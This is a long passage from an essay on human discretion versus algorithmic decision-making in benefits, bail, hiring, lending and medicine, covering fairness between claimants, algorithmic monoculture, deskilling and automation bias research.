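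Cary Coglianese defends this conclusion in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). Some claimants now wait years for a human decision that may be perfunctory. Coglianese expects that people may eventually demand a right to a machine decision, at least where machines do better.

Some theorists hold that a state has moral authority over its citizens only if those citizens can personally take part in decisions about themselves. Huq doesn't find this convincing, but says he can't fully answer it without a theory of what makes a state legitimate. Someone who shares these theorists' view could agree with everything Huq says about error rates and still insist on a human hearing.

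Solove and Matsumi doubt that it is clear, for many decisions about people, what would make one decision better than another. A court can be right or wrong about whether a defendant committed a crime, but the proper length of his sentence depends on the purpose of punishment. An algorithm may predict whether he will reoffend, but the judge must still decide how much weight to give that risk, and the prediction may distract her from doing so. Solove and Matsumi also argue, following the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, that emotions can involve an awareness of what matters. An officer could notice through her pity that a claimant is in trouble.

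Officials may still answer such questions badly. Legislators could also decide how much reoffending should count and leave the prediction to a machine. Solove and Matsumi themselves conclude that good decisions depend on good humans, which won't reassure a defendant who has a bad judge.

Cox argues that even designers who agreed with each other, and whose machine did exactly what they wanted, might be unsure what they ought to want. They usually have to fix an objective anyway. In the invented case, designers who picked the more likely view of fairness would build a machine that refuses every late claimant, although there is a 40 percent chance that each refusal is a serious wrong. They could instead program in the probabilities and how serious each mistake would be, though someone would still have to choose those numbers. Cox says only that fixing an objective can rule out this kind of reasoning,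 not that it always does.

### Exposure to another person's whim

The claimant may also have reason to fear a human decision. If the official deciding her case has discretion, her income may depend on that official's mood.

Federal sentencing in the United States shows how much the choice of official can matter. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal sentencing guidelines no longer bound judges. Differences between judges then doubled, according to research by Crystal Yang that Huq cites. A defendant who happened to get a harsh judge could receive a sentence six months longer. Huq acknowledges that a disparity doesn't by itself prove an injustice, since judges might have been fitting sentences to circumstances that the guidelines ignored. He doubts that they were, and it wouldn't explain a six-month difference that depended on which judge was available.

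For Philip Pettit, depending on a judge's goodwill would make a defendant unfree even if most judges were kind. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he suggests a "tough luck" test. When a public decision goes against you, you should be able to regard it as bad luck, without having to suspect ill will. A claimant who loses under a published rule can usually do that. But if she needs an officer's sympathy, she has a reason to flatter the officer, exaggerate her misery, and never complain.

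The rule of law supports a similar objection. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Lon Fuller argued that laws should be general and public, and that officials should follow them. If an officer follows a published rule only when she feels like it, the rule is a poor guide to what she will decide.

### Two identical claims

Suppose Ruth and Carol both apply for unemployment benefits. They lost the same job on the same day, and both returned a form three days late without an acceptable excuse. The system recommends refusing both claims. An officer talks to each on the phone, then refuses Carol's claim but approves Ruth's out of pity. The officer can't explain why she felt sorry for Ruth and not Carol.

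The officer's defenders can say that the two women may have differed even though their files were identical. Perhaps the officer could hear in Ruth's voice that she was close to collapse. Demanding proof would then have left Ruth without her rent. Carol also lost nothing that the rules entitled her to, and refusing Ruth as well would have made them equal without helping Carol.

Carol can reply that she had a claim to the same consideration as Ruth, even if she had no claim to the money. The officer may have heard distress in Ruth's voice or liked her accent, and nobody, including the officer, can tell which. The algorithm would at least have treated the two women alike. If the budget is fixed, the payment to Ruth also leaves less for other people.

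If the women were the same in every way that matters, Carol is right that the officer treated her unfairly. If they weren't, the officer may have decided well but can't show Carol that the decision was good. The algorithm avoids this problem by refusing both women, which is fair between them but may be unfair to both if the deadline is unreasonable.

An appeal probably won't help Carol. The panel would check whether the officer applied the deadline correctly, and she did. Carol may not even know that Ruth got paid.

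A duty to give reasons would help more. Huq cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's point that giving a reason commits people to some generality. If the officer writes that Ruth was in acute distress, she has to ask whether Carol was too. But if the office had enforced this duty strictly, the officer couldn't have paid Ruth without inventing a reason.

The office could also publish its grounds for leniency, such as a recent death in the family. Carol could then ask for leniency on those grounds herself, and the outcome would depend much less on whether the officer liked her. But a machine could probably apply many of these grounds too, and the published list would not cover any hardship that nobody had thought to include.

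Nevada has planned a check on the officers instead. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a tool that would use hearing transcripts and other evidence to recommend rulings on unemployment benefits, cutting the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee who agrees with the recommendation would sign the decision. If the referee revised it, the state's employment department would investigate. In the example, the department would investigate Ruth's payment but not Carol's refusal. The prospect of an investigation discourages favoritism, but it also gives the referee a reason to refuse both women.

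Each of these measures limits officers' whims by reducing their discretion, so an institution can't fully protect people from whim while leaving officers completely free to show mercy without explanation. It could compromise by allowing unexplained departures only in the claimant's favor, and regularly checking whether officers favor some groups over others. Carol would still have a complaint about Ruth, but no officer could deny Carol what the rules promised her. The compromise works less well for bail, because releasing a defendant out of sympathy may put other people at risk.

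### What people regard as fair

*Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which a total of 1,822 participants read about court cases with either a human or an algorithmic judge. Participants recognized that algorithms were cheaper and faster, but they trusted human judges more and were more willing to go to court if a human would decide. Their trust in algorithmic judges was especially low in emotionally complex cases.

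The preference seems to depend on the task. *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (Min Kyung Lee, 2018) describes an online experiment that varied whether a person or an algorithm made four managerial decisions. Participants thought algorithms and people were equally fair at mechanical tasks such as scheduling work. They considered algorithms less fair at tasks such as hiring, partly because they thought algorithms lacked intuition.

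*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which people rated proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than proceedings before a human one. The gap shrank when the AI procedure included a hearing and a decision that people could interpret. So part of what people want from a human judge may be a chance to speak and a decision they can understand.

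These participants all judged imagined cases, and someone whose own benefits are at stake might react differently. Evidence from real choices is hard to interpret too. Coglianese notes that eBay customers who use its automated dispute tool are more inclined to return than those who never have a dispute. But frequent buyers have more chances to have disputes, so the tool may not be why they come back. Huq mentions a 2018 survey by the consulting firm Accenture in which most patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care, but virtual care often means a human doctor on a screen.

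Even perfect evidence about these preferences wouldn't settle what institutions owe people. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. According to Huq, people deciding without the tool found such pipes at a far lower rate. The residents distrusted the tool, but they also had a claim to safe water. Preferences can also change with experience, and Huq thinks that what now strikes people as dehumanizing may seem ordinary to their children.

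Feeling fairly treated is also different from being treated fairly. A court could improve its ratings by adding a hearing that never affected the result, which would deceive defendants without giving them anything they had a claim to. Perceptions still matter, partly because humiliation is a harm in itself. The psychologist Tom Tyler has argued that people obey the law more readily when they think officials have treated them fairly, although Huq notes that other researchers have recently challenged the evidence for this.

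## Variation and unaided practice as safeguards

A court might have its own reasons to let judges depart from an algorithm, apart from anything it owes to judges or defendants. An institution can benefit from people who sometimes depart from the system even if the typical departure is worse than the recommendation, much as a fire drill can be worthwhile even though it interrupts work. People's mistakes may differ from the system's, and their departures may reveal what happens when someone tries something else. They can also refuse an order or an alarm that is badly wrong, and they stay in practice. Critics of discretion who assess overrides one at a time, and find that most make things worse, can miss these benefits.

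### Independent errors

Suppose three reviewers each judge 80 percent of cases correctly, and the institution adopts the majority's view. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 51.2 percent of cases (0.8³) and exactly two are right in 38.4 percent (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right in 89.6 percent. If all three instead repeat the answers of one system that is 80 percent accurate, they make the same mistakes, and the majority is right in only 80 percent of cases.

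*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) gives two conditions for majority voting to work well: the voters must do better than chance, and their errors must not be highly correlated. An independent vote adds nothing if it is no better than chance. Suppose one of the three reviewers flips a coin instead of reading the file. The other two are both right in 64 percent of cases and disagree in 32 percent, and the coin settles half of the disagreements correctly. The majority is then right 80 percent of the time, which is no better than a single reviewer. Independence also stops being an advantage if the system is accurate enough. Three people who copied a system that was right 90 percent of the time would slightly outperform the three independent reviewers.

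People make some of the same errors even without an algorithm. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, asked 336 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital to classify 30 lung scans as benign or malignant. Trainees who never had AI help were right 67.8 percent of the time. The researchers then combined these trainees' answers into imaginary committees of three. The committees were right 70.5 percent of the time, compared with the 75.6 percent expected if errors were independent, presumably because almost everyone misread some scans.

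AI help during the task brought the committees' errors closer to being independent. Trainees who had it were right 75.5 percent of the time, and their committees were right 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 84.9 percent if their errors had been independent. The trainees rejected the AI's classification in 67 percent of the cases where it was wrong and 23 percent of the cases where it was right, so they weren't just copying it. The 67 percent figure is based on only five of the 30 scans, the ones the AI misclassified. Still, seeing a system's advice doesn't always make people's errors more alike.

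A majority vote also requires several judgments of the same case, and only one judge set Keith White's bail. With a single judge per case, independence changes who suffers from errors without reducing their number. An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects may succeed with the next if employers make different mistakes, but will lose every time if they all use the same flawed score.

### When everyone uses the same algorithm

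*Algorithmic monoculture* occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can lower the average quality of decisions even when the algorithm is more accurate than people and conditions are normal.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the applicants with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked remaining applicant. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. Under the model's assumptions, the second firm would do better with a separate evaluator who ranked the applicants independently, if that evaluator were as accurate as the algorithm.

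Suppose the algorithm improves until it is just accurate enough to cancel that advantage. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm then does equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator. But both firms would do better if each used its own evaluator, because a less accurate rival more often leaves the best applicant behind. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm prefers it whatever the other does, and both still do worse than they would with human evaluators.

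The theorem shows that some algorithm has this effect for any level of human accuracy, not that every shared algorithm does. A perfect algorithm would pick the two best applicants. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a hiring market where firms take advice, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves open how large the loss could be in other models.

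Firms could use different algorithms, but large language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. The rate would have been 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Part of the overlap may come from the questions, since people might also choose a tempting wrong answer.

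Kim and colleagues also simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3 percent would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got no interview. Some of those rejections may have been right, because 20 perfect evaluators would all reject the same 75 percent.

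Later studies found similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Some correlation is expected, because an event that surprises one good forecaster will usually surprise another. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten forecasting agents that ran on the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

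### Learning from departures

Suppose a lender's algorithm predicts that 30 percent of applicants without a permanent address will default, and recommends refusing them all. The true figure is 8 percent, which would make the loans profitable. The lender can't discover this from its records, because it has never lent to anyone in the group. If a loan officer approves 50 of these applicants against the recommendation, the lender may learn from their repayments that the prediction was too high.

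Such loans can be worthwhile even if the lender expects to lose money on each one. Suppose the loans lose an average of $200 each if the algorithm is right and earn $100 each if it is wrong, and the lender gets 2,000 such applicants a year. If the algorithm is right, making 50 of these loans costs $10,000. If it is wrong, the 50 loans earn $5,000, and the lender can then earn $200,000 a year by lending to all such applicants. Counting only one year of later profits, the 50 loans pay off if there is more than about a 5 percent chance that the algorithm is wrong, assuming that 50 loans are enough to show whether it is.

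Angelova and colleagues also relied on departures from the algorithm in their study of bail judges, because they based their estimates on the judges who released nearly everyone. If all 62 judges had followed the algorithm, critics of discretion would have lost much of their evidence that the algorithm does better.

Some overrides, however, produce no useful information. When a judge jails a defendant whom the algorithm recommended releasing, the court can't learn how that defendant would have behaved if released. The loan officer's approvals could also mislead the lender, because she probably chose applicants who impressed her, and others in the group may default more often. The lender learns nothing from her overrides if nobody records them.

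### Refusing an order or an alarm

On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites signaled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at an early-warning center near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He wasn't certain, but he reported a false alarm because ground radar had not confirmed the launches and he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflected off clouds had apparently triggered the warnings.

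Petrov's case is weak evidence about how often people are right to reject an alarm. An officer who dismissed every warning of a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union would always have been right, but would have been useless in a real attack. Petrov is famous because he was right, and much of the story comes from interviews he gave later. He didn't control any missiles, so nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. He had reasons for his decision, so he is a poor example of erratic judgment. But he couldn't have proved the alarm was false in the few minutes he had, so a rule that required proof would have made him report an attack.

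People can also refuse wrong orders. A government that wants to stop its opponents' benefits needs the cooperation of many clerks if clerks process the payments, but only a few programmers if software does. However, officials can refuse good orders too. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licenses to same-sex couples after the US Supreme Court ruled that they could marry.

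*Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) argues that people make a system more resilient by handling uncertain situations that its rules don't fit. It draws on the sociologist Michel Crozier's study of a French state-owned monopoly, where rules covered almost everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so they had a lot of influence over how and when repairs happened. The factories needed the workers' discretion, but it also gave the workers power that managers couldn't control. The essay relies on cases from earlier research and doesn't measure how many errors people catch.

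### Staying in practice

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, examines what happens to the operators of industrial plants when computers take over most of their work. Designers automate because they consider operators unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks that designers don't know how to automate. Operators then have to monitor a process that rarely goes wrong, which people do badly, and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, and operators need them most when conditions are unusual. Later operators also lack the experience of manual control that the first operators of an automated plant could rely on. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

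On this argument, a doctor who works without the system gains something even if the system would have done better for that patient. The best-known test in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. As part of a randomized trial, the centers used the system on some days and not on others.

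The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before its introduction with examinations done without it in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each center. Before the introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. Afterwards they did so in 22.4 percent of 648. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower.

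The trial didn't randomize the two periods, so something else may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. A sign of this is that doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than they had without it in the first. Budzyń and colleagues interpret these figures differently, suggesting that AI looks helpful in trials partly because exposure to it makes doctors' unaided work worse.

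The drop was also largest at the centers with the highest initial rates, which might have moved closer to the average anyway. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. Even if AI did cause the drop, three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence about deskilling among clinicians only in this study.

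A more recent Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 percent after it was removed. The figures for inexperienced doctors were 31.9 and 36.3 percent. Neither change was statistically significant. But the inexperienced doctors gained more than a year of ordinary practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss, and some performed few examinations in the last phase.

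Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss may therefore fade once people stop using the system. That would not help a hospital that keeps its AI and needs its doctors to work without it when the system fails, since they would be in the same position as the Polish doctors.

In other fields, the effect seems to depend on what the system gives people. He and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who had received complete solutions to mathematics problems from a chatbot did worse after losing access to it, and report that people who received only hints or partial answers suffered less. In their own experiment, AI annotations improved unaided skill. Trainees who saw them on ten practice scans later classified 71.0 percent of new scans correctly without help, compared with 67.8 percent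 for those who had practiced without them. The annotations outlined the growth and listed its features, so they showed trainees what to look for. These trainees were novices, though, so the result is better evidence about learning a skill than about keeping one.

### Planned substitutes for whim

A critic could accept all of this and still oppose slack, because an institution that wants variation could plan it instead of waiting for employees to act on impulse. It could decide some randomly chosen cases differently, use models from several companies, and schedule times when employees work without the system. This would also be fairer, because nobody would benefit from having an accent that an officer happens to like.

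Planned randomization is better than whim for most kinds of learning. A lender that picks 50 applicants at random learns about the whole group, and everyone in it has the same chance of a loan. A court could limit randomization to defendants near the cutoff and use it only to release people. But an experiment tests only the options that somebody has already thought of, while a person using discretion can come up with a new one, as the college adviser did when she found a student classrooms close together.

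Different models are a weaker substitute for independent people because they share many errors. An institution could instead collect people's judgments before they see the system's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a rule under which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie, also without seeing the AI's answer, so neither person has to override a recommendation. If the AI and both people are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the result is right 89.6 percent of the time. This matches a majority vote of three equally accurate, independent reviewers, but only 32 percent of cases need the second person.

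Berger and colleagues applied the rule to 10 existing datasets, which covered tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and predicting rearrest. In all 10, the rule was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. But in cases where the AI was wrong, it did about 12 points worse. People who had answered correctly and then saw wrong advice kept their answer 80 percent of the time, while the tiebreaker rejected the AI's error only 47 percent of the time. The rule was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77 percent of cases. It suits an institution that wants the highest average accuracy, but it guards against the AI's mistakes less well than people who stick to their first answer.

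Scheduled practice should preserve skills better than occasional overrides, which give people practice only when they choose to disagree with the algorithm. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* compares scheduled practice to pilots regularly flying without autopilot, but offers no evidence that it works for office staff. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes testing people periodically with the AI off and dividing the change in their performance by the time between tests. A doctor whose accuracy fell from 80 to 74 percent in six months would be losing one percentage point a month. The paper tests its measures only in a simulation. People who read scans or files could practice on old cases with known answers, so that no patient or claimant would get a worse decision.

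However, the Polish study suggests that unaided days alone may not be enough. The centers performed almost half of their examinations without AI in the second period, and detection in those examinations still fell. If AI caused the drop, how an institution schedules unaided work may matter a great deal.

Refusal is the hardest of these benefits to plan. An institution can rehearse it with fake alarms and give people a second source of information, as radar was for Petrov. But leaders who give a wrong order won't plan for people to refuse it, and a system they control is unlikely to block it. The institution also can't require proof before someone refuses, since they may not have it in time. Refusal therefore does require slack, but only a limited kind. A benefits clerk could be allowed to keep a family's payments going until someone else had reviewed the case, without having to prove that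 ending them was a mistake. This wouldn't let her cut off a family that the system had approved, and it wouldn't cover Kim Davis, who withheld marriage licenses that couples had a right to.

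## Automation bias and its opposite

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a system's output, or the lack of an alert, instead of checking other available evidence. Stanislav Petrov made such a check when he compared the satellites' warning with ground radar before reporting a false alarm. People with this bias may miss a system's mistakes even when they are free to depart from its advice. Other people make the opposite error and reject advice that is better than their own judgment, and the same person can do both.

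### Bad advice and missing warnings

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, after computers had taken over much of the work in airliner cockpits. In 1992, Mosier and others had run a simulation in which an engine caught fire and an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75 percent of the pilots complied, although cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Of the pilots using a traditional checklist, 25 percent made the same mistake.

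Pilots who shut down the healthy engine made a *commission error*, which means acting on wrong advice when other evidence could have shown it was wrong. An *omission error* means failing to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, a plane on autopilot may drift from its planned altitude without setting off an alarm, and the pilot may fail to correct it even though the altimeter shows the drift. In a benefits office, a clerk would make a commission error by stopping a family's payments over a false fraud alert, and an omission error by missing an obvious fraud that the system hadn't flagged.

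Neither kind of mistake shows automation bias unless there was evidence against the system. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction when every instrument reading is consistent with it has been unlucky. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude mistakes caused by an unreasonable workload. If an office gives a clerk thirty seconds for each file, she doesn't have time to read the payslip that would have cleared the family, and the office is at fault.

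### Weak and strong forms

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of the bias. In *weak automation bias*, people follow the system without looking at contrary evidence they could easily have consulted, as when a clerk never opens the payslip. In *strong automation bias*, they know about the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway, as when a clerk reads the payslip, sees that the family is entitled to the money, and still stops the payments, assuming the computer knows better.

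The paper's military example is closer to the strong form. During the 2003 Iraq War, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three crew members. Investigators later found that the operators had followed the system's classification of the planes as threats, even though they had noticed errors in some of its displays.

The difference affects what we can blame people for. Jovchevski and colleagues compare the weak form to negligence, because the person failed to look. They think that in the strong form people defer to the system, treating it as a higher authority than the evidence in front of them. In their view, this deference interferes with people's autonomy and with a professional's duty to exercise judgment.

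Weak automation bias closely resembles *complacency*, which is lax monitoring of a system that usually works. But an operator who stops watching the screen is complacent even if no error results.

*Anchoring* is the tendency for people's estimates to shift toward a number they have already seen. Suppose a doctor would have estimated on her own that 20 percent of the cells in a tissue sample were cancerous. Instead, she sees an AI's estimate of 40 percent, examines the sample carefully, and settles on 30. She has checked the evidence, but the AI's number may have influenced how she read it. A colleague's number could have had the same effect, so anchoring doesn't depend on automation.

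### When following the system is justified

Following a system is often the right thing to do, even when it leads to mistakes. Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80 percent of the time, a system is right 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, on average:

- both are right in 76 (0.80 × 0.95),
- only the system is right in 19 (0.20 × 0.95),
- only the person is right in 4 (0.80 × 0.05), and
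- both are wrong in 1 (0.20 × 0.05).

The person and the system disagree in 23 cases, and the system is right in 19 of those, or 83 percent. If the person knows this and has no other information, they should follow the system every time. They will lose 4 correct answers but fix 19 wrong ones, which raises their accuracy from 80 to 95 percent.

When the person and the system disagree, the odds are 19 to 4, or 4.75 to 1, that the system is right. Further evidence for the person's answer has to outweigh those odds before that answer becomes the more likely one.

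Suppose a colleague who is also right 80 percent of the time independently agrees with the person. Their agreement is four times as likely if the system is wrong (0.80 / 0.20), but the system is still right in 54 percent of such cases. If a second such colleague also agrees, the system is right in only 23 percent of cases, and following it would be a mistake. A laboratory test that is right 95 percent of the time would be enough by itself to justify overruling the system, because a result supporting the person is 19 times as likely if the system is wrong.

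So a person who follows the system despite knowing of contrary evidence isn't necessarily biased. It is reasonable to follow the system when one colleague disagrees with it, but not when the laboratory test does. Jovchevski and colleagues allow for this by describing the trust behind strong automation bias as unwarranted, but an observer can't tell whether trust is unwarranted without knowing how reliable the system and the contrary evidence are.

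Someone who doesn't look for evidence would make about 4 errors in the 23 disagreements. Ordering the test every time and following its result would reduce that to about 1, so it would take about eight tests to prevent each error. Skipping the test would be careless if it only requires a glance at an instrument, but trusting the system in some cases may be reasonable if the test is a painful biopsy.

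A system with high average accuracy can also be weak on particular cases. Suppose a system is right 95 percent of the time overall but only 60 percent of the time for patients with a rare condition, while the doctor is right 80 percent of the time for all patients. When they disagree about a patient with the rare condition, the system is right only 27 percent of the time. A doctor who follows the system in these cases is biased if she knows this, but not if she had no way of finding out.

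### Counting reversed judgments

Researchers usually measure automation bias by recording a person's first judgment, showing them the system's advice, and asking again. They count how often wrong advice reversed a correct first judgment. Medical researchers call each reversal an accepted *negative consultation*.

The result depends heavily on the denominator. The person who sensibly followed the 95 percent accurate system reversed 4 correct judgments, which is 4 percent of all cases, 5 percent of the 80 correct first judgments, and 100 percent of the correct first judgments for which the system's advice was wrong. By the last measure, someone making the best possible use of the system looks completely biased. The measure counts harmful reversals, but showing that they were unreasonable requires separate evidence.

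Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used the measure with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of cells that were tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need such estimates because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumor DNA. At least two weeks later, the experts assessed the same images again, this time with an AI's estimates displayed. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

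Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate of the share of tumor cells as correct if it was on the same side of 25 percent as the true figure, because one common genetic test needs at least that share. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, experts moved their estimate to the other side of 25 percent to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. The researchers report an automation bias rate of 7 percent (38 / 560), within the range of 6 to 11 percent that an earlier review found in other medical fields.

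The 560 includes cases in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, so wrong advice couldn't have reversed a correct judgment in them. If experts were right and the AI wrong in 150 cases, to use an invented number, the rate for those cases would be 25 percent. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, people gave up 20 percent of correct answers after wrong advice. That is almost three times the pathologists' rate, but the two rates have different denominators.

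The AI also may not have caused all 38 reversals. An expert who estimates 24 percent one day might estimate 27 percent two weeks later without any advice. The experiment had no group that assessed the images twice without AI, so it is unknown how many reversals would have happened anyway.

When the experts had the AI, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with one. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because they always worked without the AI first. But when experts moved their estimates across the 25 percent line to agree with the AI, they introduced nine more errors than they corrected. A tool can therefore improve estimates on average while making some of the decisions based on them worse.

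### How far advice moves an estimate

Reversals miss smaller changes, so researchers also calculate the *weight of advice*:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

The doctor who raised her estimate from 20 to 30 percent after seeing advice of 40 percent has a weight of advice of 10 / 20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

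Rosbach and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much the experts' final estimates depended on each source. The experts' first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. The researchers interpret this as moderate anchoring. But if two estimates are independent and about equally accurate, averaging them is sensible, so a weight near one-half doesn't show bias.

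Experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. They apparently recognized some of the bad advice but didn't disregard it entirely. Part of the difference may also come from looking at the image again, since a careful second look would bring an expert closer to the truth, and so closer to the AI whenever the AI was right.

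### Errors that people can't recognize

People may also miss a system's errors because they don't understand the task. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse-gas figures from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly found in it, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves to control the errors. They scored the workers on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

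Workers caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of errors when spotting them required applying the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. The rules were on the screen each time, but many workers presumably didn't know how to use them. In one case, 79 percent of workers rejected a correct AI answer that took specialist knowledge to confirm.

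Those failures don't look much like automation bias, since the workers may well have looked at the evidence and misread it. The experiment had no group that extracted figures without the AI's suggestions, so it can't show how many of the mistakes the suggestions caused.

### Changing only the label

People accept wrong advice from other people too. Researchers can isolate the effect of automation by giving everyone the same advice and changing only whether they are told it came from a person or a machine.

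*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list marking each of its five answers as correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Some saw an exercise with four correct answers and a fair grade of 8, so the suggestion was too harsh. Others saw one with a single correct answer and a fair grade of 2, so the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers told a random group of teachers that the 5 came from a colleague, and told the rest that it came from an algorithmic grading system. The teachers then gave their own grade.

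When the suggested grade of 5 was too harsh, teachers' grades were on average 1.38 points away from the fair grade if the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.58 points if it came from the algorithm, a raw difference of about 14 percent. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.30 points, or 22 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.50 points.

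The suggested grade was wrong by 3 points, and teachers corrected roughly half of that error whether the suggestion was labeled as coming from an AI or a colleague. The AI label made their oversight worse, but most of the remaining error was there even when they thought a colleague had suggested the grade.

When the suggestion was too lenient, the average gap was 1.93 points for the colleague and 1.81 for the algorithm, not a statistically significant difference. The confidence interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41 points, so it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. But in an analysis of both groups together, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient grades.

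The teachers were grading an imaginary student, and their only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. They might be more careful when a real student's future is at stake. But the list of correct and incorrect answers made the error unusually easy to see, and real grading is often more ambiguous.

Other research also suggests that the setting matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't had experts doing tasks that fit their work. Many of the nine that did gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker in studies that gave experts realistic tasks. The pathologists and teachers show that expertise doesn't remove the problem, but results from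 online workers may exaggerate how often professionals have it.

### Effort, time pressure and trust

Accepting a system's answer takes less effort than checking it. Skitka and her colleagues thought this was the main cause of automation bias, because people generally try to avoid mental work.

Beck and colleagues tested one version of this explanation. Half of their workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The workers who had to enter corrections missed more of the AI's errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was no lower, at 68 percent compared with 66 percent for the others. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to disagree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

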